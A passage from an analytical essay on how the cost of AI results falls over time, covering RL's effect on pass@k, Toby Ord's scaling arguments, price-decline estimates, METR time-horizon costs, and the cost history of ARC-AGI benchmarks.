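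Other research suggests that the answer depends on the tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the model's original training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were neither too easy nor too hard for it. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, used standard mathematics and programming problems, which models had already seen plenty of.

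The newest result favours Yue's view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked inside models for signs of how they represent arithmetic errors. RLVR improved the answers by changing the probabilities of the final outputs, and left those internal representations largely unchanged. This may not hold for reasoning harder than arithmetic.

A new ability is also hard to distinguish from a more reliable old one. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 80% per step, it will complete the task about once in 87 attempts. The model can then do a task that was practically impossible for it before, though it has learned no new kind of step.

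The dispute matters less for predicting costs than it might seem, because if a system has already reached a score with 256 attempts, a cheaper successor only has to reach the same score with fewer. Training that brings pass@1 closer to the original pass@256 would be enough. Yue and colleagues found that six reinforcement learning methods all left pass@1 more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256, so there is plenty of room for this kind of improvement.

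However, the savings in these experiments were small. In the table above, one attempt after GRPO solved slightly more than the 76.2% solved by two attempts before it. Training does remove the need to work out which of two answers is right, but Chen and colleagues think some of the short-term gain comes from learning to present answers in the form the grader accepts.

Training increased the number of attempts the model needed to reach higher scores. The untrained model needed about 16 attempts to solve 91% of the problems, while the GRPO model needed 64. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* warns that the problems most at risk from training are those a model solves only occasionally, which are also the ones where extra attempts help most. Developers who want a cheap model for everyday use and a strong one for long searches might therefore need to train them differently.

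### Ord's case against cheap gains from training

Toby Ord doubts that reinforcement learning can replace much inference compute. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues from OpenAI's published results that a gain requiring a 100-fold increase in inference compute typically requires a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. On the AIME mathematics exam, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. He found a similar trend in a chart covering both o1 and o3, where a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

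If both kinds of compute raise scores at these steady rates, a tenfold increase in training compute replaces only about a threefold increase in inference compute. In Hex, it replaced about a fifteenfold increase. The comparison is rough because Jones measured the trade-off directly, while Ord inferred it from separate charts, and Epoch AI has criticised how he read the slopes.

At Ord's rate, a developer would have to spend 100 times as much on reinforcement learning to make a given score ten times cheaper to reach. This saves money overall only if the developer would otherwise spend more than about 110 times the original cost of that training on running the model. Developers could afford such increases when reinforcement learning runs were small, but Ord expects the increases to become impractical soon.

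One reason for the poor rate is that a long attempt may give the model very little to learn from. A reward that only records success or failure provides at most one bit per attempt, and about 0.01 bits on average if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Ordinary training on text, by contrast, corrects the model at every token. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which introduces a series of Ord's essays, gives his estimate that an hour of reinforcement learning can give a model between 1,000 and a million times less information than an hour of ordinary training.

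Ord also argues that training often raises scores by making each attempt longer. He thinks most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from letting models make good use of longer chains of thought, with only some improvement at a fixed length. His comparison of two Claude models supports this, since most of the reasoning model's gain came from extra tokens.

Longer attempts could undo most of the saving in the example at the start, where training cut the average number of attempts from 1,000 to 10 and the cost of a correct answer from $10 to 10 cents. If each attempt also became 30 times as long, a correct answer would cost $3, which is about a third of the original cost instead of a hundredth.

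Some replies accept that costs will rise but argue that the results will be worth more. In the discussion thread, one participant understood OpenAI to be arguing this, with the value of better models growing exponentially alongside their costs. But the participant pointed out that at a fixed hourly wage, a task that takes a person twice as long is worth only twice as much, which can't justify more than doubling the compute. They thought this objection was probably too simple, since being able to finish a longer task may be worth more than the hours it saves. Even if it is, the argument only explains why people would pay for expensive AI, and gives no reason to expect it to become cheap.

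A stronger reply is that Ord's rate describes particular training runs, and developers can find better methods. Cai and colleagues used a few dozen teacher solutions to get gains that ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce. Distillation also avoids much of the compute use that Ord describes, because the student learns from every token of a solution and doesn't have to repeat the teacher's search. His figures are therefore a better guide to the compute needed to reach a new level of ability than to the compute needed to copy one that a larger model already has.

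In the thread, Ord predicts that developers will return to larger initial training runs for some of their gains, rather than relying on longer reasoning alone. He expects them to settle on a mixture of larger initial runs, reinforcement learning and more inference compute.

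## How fast costs fall and what forecasters infer from it

The cost of reaching a given score falls not only when models are trained on the results of search, but also when chips improve, engineers find faster ways to run the same model, and competing companies cut their profit margins. Forecasters usually combine these effects into one yearly rate and use it to estimate how long it will take for an expensive ability to cost as little as paying a person to do the same work.

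### A formula for the wait

Suppose a system does a task for G times what a person would charge, and the cost of reaching the same score falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, the system costs G/r^t times as much as the person. The two costs are equal when r^t = G, so the wait in years is

t = ln(G) / ln(r)

| Cost today, as a multiple of a person's (G) | r = 4 | r = 10 | r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
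| 10 | 1.7 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 1,000 | 5.0 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 10,000 | 6.6 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |

Even a large error in G changes the wait only moderately. The o3 preview cost about 900 times ARC Prize's $5 fee per puzzle, so the wait is about three years if costs fall tenfold each year (r = 10). If a person's time is worth $0.30 per puzzle instead, G is 17 times larger but the wait is only 1.2 years longer. The wait is more sensitive to r, and would be almost ten years if costs halved each year (r = 2).

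The formula assumes that r stays constant and that the AI does all the work. A reader commenting on one of the price studies below pointed out that real work also involves retries, checking and a person who approves the result. If a person's checking costs a fraction h of the full wage, the AI's cost has to fall to 1 − h of the wage, and the wait becomes ln(G/(1 − h))/ln(r). At r = 10, checking that costs half the wage adds about four months. If checking a result costs as much as doing the task, no price cut is enough.

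### Cheaper tokens and cheaper answers

AI companies usually charge by the token, so token prices are the easiest cost data to collect. In 2025, Epoch AI took leading models' scores on six benchmarks over three years and measured how fast the token price of matching each score had fallen. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell 40-fold a year.

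These rates come from fitted lines, some of which cover very short periods. The steepest line tracks the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, using four models released between May and December 2024. The actual price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, or about 62-fold in seven months. To fall 900-fold in a year, prices would have had to keep falling at a similar pace for five more months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last.

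Token prices are also misleading when newer models write more. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens on a question, while a new reasoning model costs $1 per million but uses 40,000. The token price has fallen tenfold, but the cost of an answer has doubled from two cents to four.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. They estimated how fast the price of a run fell at a fixed score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science and mathematics questions. The estimate for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because it used only 19 models.

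This estimate is lower than most of Epoch AI's partly because Gundlach and colleagues counted all the tokens. They also had far more models per benchmark, and their data start later, so they may have missed unusually rapid falls in the technology's first years.

Epoch AI has since published its own estimate, based on the cost per question. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. A summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, reports declines of 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. In one of their examples, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents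 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents.

Roodman and Bye also found that costs fall fastest when a score is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those two points and then stays at 4.7-fold, the cost of a result falls from 100 times a person's wage to the wage itself in 1.4 years, compared with 1.8 years at a constant 13-fold rate. A fall from 10,000 times the wage takes 4.2 years instead of 3.6. Assuming a constant rate therefore makes the wait look too long for moderately expensive results and too short for extremely expensive ones.

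Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern. The cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Both findings suggest that an expensive new result will get cheaper quickly at first. But the 30-cent example is an ordinary use of a commercial model, while the o3 preview cost about 15,000 times as much per question. Costs might fall faster for a score that depends on a thousand attempts, because a modest improvement in the model can make most of them unnecessary, but the benchmark trends can't confirm this.

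### What a falling price measures

A price depends on how much computation a task takes, what that computation costs, and the seller's markup or discount. Only the first reflects better algorithms, meaning improvements in models and the software that runs them.

To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of the hardware. The researchers divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining threefold yearly improvement to algorithms.

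That figure is quite uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their estimate for GPQA Diamond of 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. If algorithms were the only source of savings, the cost of a result would take about six years to fall from 1,000 times a person's wage to the wage itself. It would take 16 years at the low end of the interval and less than four at the high end.

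Sellers' pricing decisions can distort r in either direction. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, which would make the early fall in price larger than the fall in cost. Another reader of their article objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so users pay less than the real cost. A constant subsidy doesn't change r, but a growing one inflates it. For example, if a company charges its full cost one year and half its cost the next, the price halves without any technical progress.

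Weak demand can also lower prices. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that token prices fell sharply in the months before October 2026, raising doubts about whether demand for computing is as strong as investors had assumed. He adds that no single token price covers the whole market.

The estimated rate of decline is also much lower for the market as a whole than for the cheapest model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model capability based on 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price per token for a given level of capability fell about 40% a year, which corresponds to an r of 1.7. All of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and none of it occurred between January and July 2026.

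Zhu's index measures prices across the whole range of models. A buyer who wants a particular task done can choose the cheapest model that does it, so the estimates from Roodman and from Gundlach and colleagues suit the waiting-time formula better. But the lowest prices in Zhu's data also fell more slowly than those studies report.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence against the faster estimates, because the token counts all came from mid-2026 and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest. A more serious problem is that some models may have seen benchmark questions in training. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of this, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated fall in prices was much slower under two of the three statistical methods. Leaked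 questions could inflate the other estimates too, by letting a small, cheap model reach a score it couldn't reach on new questions.

The table shows how much the choice of measure affects the wait.

| What falls | Fall per year | Wait if a result costs 1,000 times a person's wage |
|---|---|---|
| Token price of GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond (Epoch AI, 2025) | 40-fold | 1.9 years |
| Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score (Roodman) | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
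| Price of a benchmark run at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5-fold to 10-fold | 3.0 to 4.3 years |
| The part of that fall due to algorithms (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| List price per token across the market at fixed capability (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 13.5 years |

### The newest abilities can get more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available models on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. Those models were larger and wrote longer chains of thought. About half of the improvement in GPQA Diamond scores over time was associated with higher spending, but the share was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering.

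Both trends can hold at once because the best score keeps rising. A company might spend ten times as much as it did last year to set a new record, while the cost of matching last year's record falls to a tenth of what it was.

Suppose that the cost of setting a new record, relative to a person's wage, grows by a factor of g each year. By the waiting-time formula, a record set one year later then takes an extra ln(g)/ln(r) years to become affordable. If g is 3 and r is 10, this is about half a year, so affordable AI advances at about two-thirds of the pace of the records. If g is 18 instead, it advances at less than half their pace. Under these assumptions, affordable AI keeps improving but falls further behind the most expensive systems.

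But a higher cost doesn't always mean a higher G. Greenblatt pointed out that newer models may be doing longer jobs, for which a person would also charge more.

### Whether agents are getting more expensive

In December 2025, Toby Ord asked whether AI agents' cost per hour of human work was growing along with the length of the tasks they could complete. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures this length as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. Horizons had been growing exponentially, but METR reported the best performance each agent could reach, regardless of cost.

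Ord used a METR chart showing how each agent's horizon grew with the money it could spend on a task. For each agent, he divided the spending limit by the horizon reached at that limit and found the lowest hourly rate. These rates ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The rate was much higher near the limit of what an agent could do, reaching $350 an hour for tasks at o3's full horizon of an hour and a half. Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, so Ord concluded that part of METR's trend came from spending that could not keep growing.

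The chart covered only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Much of the upward trend comes from o3 and GPT-5. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord said he had found only "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

In METR's records of individual runs, when agents succeed at tasks near their time horizon, the computation typically costs about 3% of what a person would charge, and this percentage has not increased as horizons have grown. Ord's results differ largely because he divided the spending limit by the horizon. The limit has to be high enough for the hardest tasks an agent can complete, and most runs cost far less. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but under Ord's method GPT-5 needs a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

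In the run data, the time horizon still doubles about every three months even if a run counts as a success only when it costs less than 1/32 of a person's fee. This is fairly strong evidence that METR's trend doesn't depend on rising spending. The 3% figure is probably too low for typical work, since agents are more likely to succeed at tasks that happen to be cheap. It also leaves out failed runs, which add noticeably to the cost for early reasoning models such as o1 and o3.

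Failures matter more as tasks get longer. In another essay, Ord suggested that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute of work that a task would take a person. If the agent's time horizon is H, its chance of completing a task of length L is 2^(−L/H), and it needs 2^(L/H) attempts on average. The cost of a success therefore grows exponentially with task length, while a person's fee grows only in proportion to it.

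If each attempt costs 3% of the person's fee and software can recognise a success at no cost, the agent is cheaper than the person on tasks up to about five times its time horizon. Making each attempt ten times cheaper raises this limit to only 8.4 times the horizon, but doubling the horizon doubles the limit. In this simple model, more reliable agents do much more than cheaper computation to make long tasks affordable.

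### What forecasters infer

Ryan Greenblatt thinks that if AI can do a task at ten times a person's cost, it will probably be able to do it far more cheaply within a few years. With G at 10, the AI matches the person's cost within three years if r is at least 2.2, and reaches a tenth of it if r is at least 4.6. The estimates of r from Roodman and from Gundlach and colleagues are both above 4.6. Zhu's market-wide rate would be too slow, since the AI would take four and a half years just to match the person's cost. Greenblatt's view is therefore well supported for tasks like those in the benchmarks, and less so where a person has to check every result.

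The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that inference costs will rise but stay below the cost of hiring a person for the same task. He is assuming that G stays below 1, in which case there is no wait for costs to fall and r hardly matters. He based this on an analysis he did in 2022, which he said he should probably revisit. The METR run data support his view for ordinary use of agents, but the o3 preview is a clear exception.

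Ord expects inference scaling to raise the price of the first human-level systems, so G would be large when they arrive. In an exchange with Kokotajlo, he argued that users won't pay enough to make such systems widely available immediately. Many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI, and he thought $10 was about the most that most people would pay in the near future. Once spending reached that limit, companies could increase the computation used per question only as fast as computation got cheaper, which he estimated at about threefold a year. At that rate, the cost of a system that starts at 1,000 times a person's wage would take about six years to fall to that wage.

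Kokotajlo replied that people will pay much more for models that can do longer and more valuable tasks. That seems more plausible for businesses than for consumers. Ord agreed that some industrial users might pay far more, but he remained sceptical. Ord's r is close to the algorithmic estimate from Gundlach and colleagues but well below the total price declines that they and Roodman measured. He assumed a similarly slow decline when he forecast that o3's ARC score would become affordable around 2030.

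*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a January 2025 analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that timelines for artificial general intelligence were "largely unchanged, but might be a year closer". It put o3's cost at about $3,000 per ARC puzzle and assumed that costs fall about tenfold a year. On those figures, an affordable system would follow the first expensive one by about three years.

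The suggested one-year change came from two forecasting websites, whose predicted dates each became a year earlier after OpenAI announced o3. The estimate on one of them, Metaculus, had already fluctuated between 2031 and 2033 for almost two years, so the change may have been noise. Both sites predict when a sufficiently capable system will exist, not when it will be cheap, so r has little direct effect on their forecasts. It matters much more to the analysis's other conclusion, that there is less danger of a company suddenly running hundreds of millions of copies of the first human-level AI. If each copy costs 1,000 times more to run than expected, a company can't do this until costs have fallen.

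In a reply to the analysis, the writer Gwern argued that companies have little reason to sell such an expensive system. They can use it to generate training data for the next model and repeat this, bringing the cost of an even better model down to 100 times that of an ordinary one, then ten times, then the same. The public might never see the expensive stage. On this view, r is high because companies put their computing power into making the system cheaper, and outsiders who measure only published prices would miss part of the fall in costs.

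Another commenter asked where the feedback would come from outside programming and formal proofs, since nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a book summary is good. If other fields do lack such feedback, r should be highest in programming and mathematics, where most of the price data also come from.

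## ARC-AGI followed from an expensive score to a cheap one

ARC-AGI is the best-documented test of whether a cheap system soon matches an expensive one, because ARC Prize publishes scores and estimated costs for the major models it tests. On the first version of the benchmark, it took about 14 months for a model to beat the o3 preview's best score for less than a person would charge. The two later versions give some idea of how well this result generalizes to tasks that developers had less chance to prepare for.

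### What the o3 preview cost

ARC Prize ran the preview at two settings in December 2024. With six attempts at each of 100 unpublished puzzles, it solved 75.7% of them for $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5% for $4,560 per puzzle. In points per tenfold increase in cost, the slope is

(87.5 − 75.7) / log₁₀(4,560 / 26) ≈ 5.3

This figure is rough, since five more or fewer correct answers in one of the runs would change it by about two points. On the 400 public puzzles, the smaller run scored 82.8% and the larger run scored 91.5% using about 86 times as many tokens, which gives a slope of about 4.5.

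If the same trend held down to a single attempt, at about $4.45, the preview would have scored about 72%. The real score was probably lower, because with only one answer there is nothing to vote on. Even so, the preview probably got most of its score for roughly the $5 that ARC Prize paid people, and the last 15 points or so cost a thousand times more.

OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize had to guess a price per token, and it revised the guess twice. The larger run used about 57 million tokens per puzzle. The first estimates assumed about $60 per million tokens, or roughly $3,000 per puzzle. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher, and the implied cost rose to about $30,000. In December 2025, it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million, which gives $4,560. The slope is the same at any of these prices because both runs used the same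 model.

Ord (2025) wrote on Twitter after the March revision that many people had told him o3's price would quickly come down, but it had gone up tenfold instead. On the revised chart, o3 was barely above the trend set by o1, and he thought its training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the difference. He calculated that o3 wrote about as many words per puzzle in the larger run as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains, for puzzles his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes. He was more impressed by o3-mini, which broke the trend with a thousandth of the compute.

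The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 also failed to match the preview's performance at a lower price. ARC Prize measured its score at 41% on the low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but they were probably the easier ones. OpenAI said that the released model had less compute available than the preview and, unlike the preview, had not been trained directly on ARC puzzles. Four months after the preview's record score, the price estimate had risen and no model that could match the score was on sale.

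### Ord's forecast and the outcome

Ord had made his forecast in January 2025, in his article for Forethought. He put o3's cost at $3,000 per puzzle and a person's at $3, a 1,000-fold gap. Epoch AI estimated that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold, and compute got about 1.4 times cheaper. At those rates, costs fall about fourfold a year and a 1,000-fold gap closes in about five years. Ord's best guess was that AI systems would beat o3's 88% at human cost in less than six years.

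He also listed reasons why this might be wrong. Epoch AI's threefold figure was uncertain, nobody knew how many more such improvements were possible, and the figure described training efficiency, which might improve faster or slower than the efficiency of running a model.

The table shows what happened on ARC-AGI-1.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
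| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

ARC Prize announced the GPT-5.2 Pro result as a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency in one year, in a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. At $11.64, the model still cost two to four times as much as a person. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.52, well below a person's fee. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* gives the lowest estimate of human cost, $0.30 to $0.60, and even that range includes Gemini's price. Gemini's figures also come from ARC Prize's own test on the unpublished puzzles, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

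Ord's "less than six years" was literally correct, but his central estimate of about five years was nearly four years too long. Closing a 1,000-fold gap in 14 months requires costs to fall about 370-fold a year, and he had assumed they would fall only fourfold.

The cost fell partly because o3's score rose so slowly with spending that a better model could skip most of the repeated attempts. At 5.3 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending, the o3 preview would have needed about $17,000 per puzzle to match GPT-5.2 Pro's 90.5%. Ord's fourfold rate came from training, which had no comparable repeated attempts to remove.

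Cheap methods were also closer to o3's score than its price suggested. When ARC Prize announced the record in December 2024, it mentioned that a large ensemble of low-compute entries to its competition could score 81% on a different hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. So people already knew that most of the benchmark didn't require thousands of dollars per puzzle.

### Whether the saving is only fewer attempts

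*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes most of the 390-fold fall in cost to reduced parallelism, meaning fewer attempts per puzzle, and calls this engineering optimization rather than a real advance in reasoning. Its evidence is the difference in cost between the preview's two runs, which made six and 1,024 attempts per puzzle.

But in the same two runs, cutting the attempts to six reduced the cost 175-fold, to $26, and lowered the score by 11.8 points. GPT-5.2 Pro cost less than half as much as the six-attempt run and scored 14.8 points higher. Fewer attempts can explain the lower cost but not the higher score.

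It is fairer to compare systems with the same score. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compares Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75% at $0.493 per puzzle, with the preview, which scored 75% at $200. The $200 figure uses the old o1-pro price. Using the later estimate of $26, the cost fell about 53-fold in 11 months, or about 75-fold a year, which is close to the rate Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores. The same post reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a more expensive mode of the model, scored 87.5%, the same as the preview's larger run. It presumably cost about $44 per puzzle, which would be a hundredth of the cost of that run.

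The survey's own figures support the same conclusion. It lists Gemini 3 Flash at 84.7% for $0.17, 9 points higher than the preview's six-attempt run at about 1/150 of the cost. The change from 1,024 attempts to six doesn't affect this comparison, because the preview run already used only six.

Prices can fall for reasons unrelated to the model, so it helps to count tokens as well. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's price as $12 per million output tokens. At that price, $0.52 buys at most about 43,000 tokens, fewer than the preview wrote in a single one of its 1,024 attempts. The fall from $4,560 to $0.52 is about 8,800-fold, and it splits into two parts:

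- about 1,300-fold from using fewer tokens (57 million down to 43,000)
- about 7-fold from a lower price per token ($80 down to $12)

The survey is therefore right about where the money went. Nearly all of the saving comes from attempts that the newer model doesn't make. It is wrong to treat this as an alternative to better reasoning, because the newer model scores 98% without those attempts, and the preview would have scored about 72% at best. Needing fewer attempts for the same score is what it means for a model to become more efficient. (The split says nothing about the computation behind each token, since neither company has published the size of its model.)

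Parallelism can't explain the improvement from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released three months later at the same price per token. On ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, the older model scored 31.1% for $0.81 per puzzle and the newer one scored 77.1% for $0.96. On a broad set of other tests, the newer model did significantly better while using about the same number of tokens.

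### Whether developers trained for the test

A more serious objection is that companies may have got better at ARC puzzles in particular. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say in *ARC Prize 2025* that a new kind of overfitting is now happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "accidentally or intentionally". The hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, so a model trained on many public and synthetic puzzles can do well on the hidden ones without having seen them. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour codes unprompted, but they say they can't measure how much such training helps.

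Outright leakage is also possible. Most of the scores in this section come from what ARC Prize calls its semi-private set. The companies' models have to read these puzzles to be tested on them, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that this creates some risk of leakage.

However, OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on ARC puzzles, so the objection applies to the earlier, expensive score as well as the later, cheaper ones. The later models may still have been trained on far more puzzles. The 2025 competition winner, a team called NVARC, used 266,000 synthetic puzzles, and a large company could generate more.

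If practice explains much of the fall in cost, the ARC-AGI-1 record supports a narrower prediction that expensive scores become cheap on the kinds of task developers choose to train for. That would still cover a lot of valuable work, but the record would be much weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has prepared a model for.

### ARC-AGI-2: the same thing again, faster

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version, but its rules usually combine more steps. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, the average rose from 1.3 steps to 2.7. People who took the test scored 60% on average, though each puzzle was solved by at least two people.

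In December 2024, ARC Prize had warned that o3 might score under 30% on it even with high compute. The released o3 didn't reach 3%. Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (medium reasoning) | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
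| Early 2026 | Search across several models | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |

Two of these systems scored higher by using heavy search. The company Poetiq wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in software that repeatedly revised its answers, which added 23 points and multiplied the cost by 38. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes the system that scored 72.9%, which gave each puzzle to models from three companies and had further models judge the candidate answers. The cost of its official run is somewhat inflated, because it probably included many paid retries. In a separate run on the public puzzles, 84% of the system's calls to GPT-5.2 failed. That run cost $19.69 per puzzle and scored 76.1%.

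Gemini 3.1 Pro matched that score at a twentieth of the cost. The search system used GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so Gemini's result came at most about two months later. On ARC-AGI-1, the equivalent gap was over a year, but the original score had cost far more.

Most systems scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, whatever their method, and the survey took this as a sign of a fundamental limit in combining rules. It also said that leading models narrowed the gap only at a cost orders of magnitude higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a counterexample, since its score fell by about a fifth while its cost per puzzle less than doubled.

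The competition for systems that run offline on limited hardware is stronger evidence. NVARC won in 2025 with 24%, at about $0.20 per puzzle. Two months later, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching the 85% target was now mostly an engineering problem, but that doing it efficiently still needed "fundamental science and new ideas". In December 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Because the systems run offline, these puzzles never reach a company's servers, which makes them the best protected from leakage.

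It is debatable whether this took new ideas. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. It runs several copies of an open model with 176 billion parameters, which write and test programs in separate workspaces. A further step then checks and revises their answers. To fit the model onto the hardware, Frieder removed parts of it, stored the remaining parameters at very low precision, and recovered some of the lost quality through distillation. One submission also used reinforcement learning on the agents' earlier attempts. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together rather than to any one, so it seems to owe more to engineering than to a new idea.

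ARC-AGI-2 can't settle the question of benchmark-specific training, however, because practice on coloured grids helps with both versions.

### ARC-AGI-3: a change of format

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes games in which the player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to explore, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The official score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time, so finishing a level very inefficiently earns little.

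Models' skill at the earlier versions didn't carry over to ARC-AGI-3 at first. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score at launch was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of that spring's leading models. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%.

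Then in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000. With an OpenAI harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, again with OpenAI's harness. Faisal gives its score with the standard harness as 70.3%, behind the 81.2% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

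Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects to OpenAI's use of the higher number. The 37-point gap is large, but the title exaggerates. The harness lets the model keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, as people do without help, and contains no strategies for the games. Even without that feature, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times the best verified score from July.

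Zeng and colleagues built a better example of a harness that does a lot. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4% without any change to the model. The model evidently had much of the ability in July, and its low official scores partly reflected how the test presented the games.

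### Fewer actions, at a higher price

ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in action efficiency, meaning how few actions a player needs to work out and win a game. It thought that even an AI that could finish the games might have to explore much more than a person. To set a human baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

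In ARC Prize's test, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize accepted that its expectation had been wrong for leading models, though it still holds for brute-force methods. Once a leading model has inferred how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, or more so.

This is strong evidence that Astra does not win by trying everything, since each trial in the game counts as an action. The model's notes also support this. It tracked objects, positions and rules in a compact notation it made up as it played, and used them to plan several moves ahead.

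Action efficiency is different from cost efficiency. A system could run an hour of expensive computation before making one perfect move, whereas people can try a move with almost no effort just to see what happens.

Astra still cost more per game than people did. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. The whole benchmark was expected to contain about 150 games, according to the survey. Even if Astra's $19,000 run had covered all of them, it would have cost about $125 per game, seven times the most a person earned per game. The run covered only the semi-private games, so the true ratio is higher.

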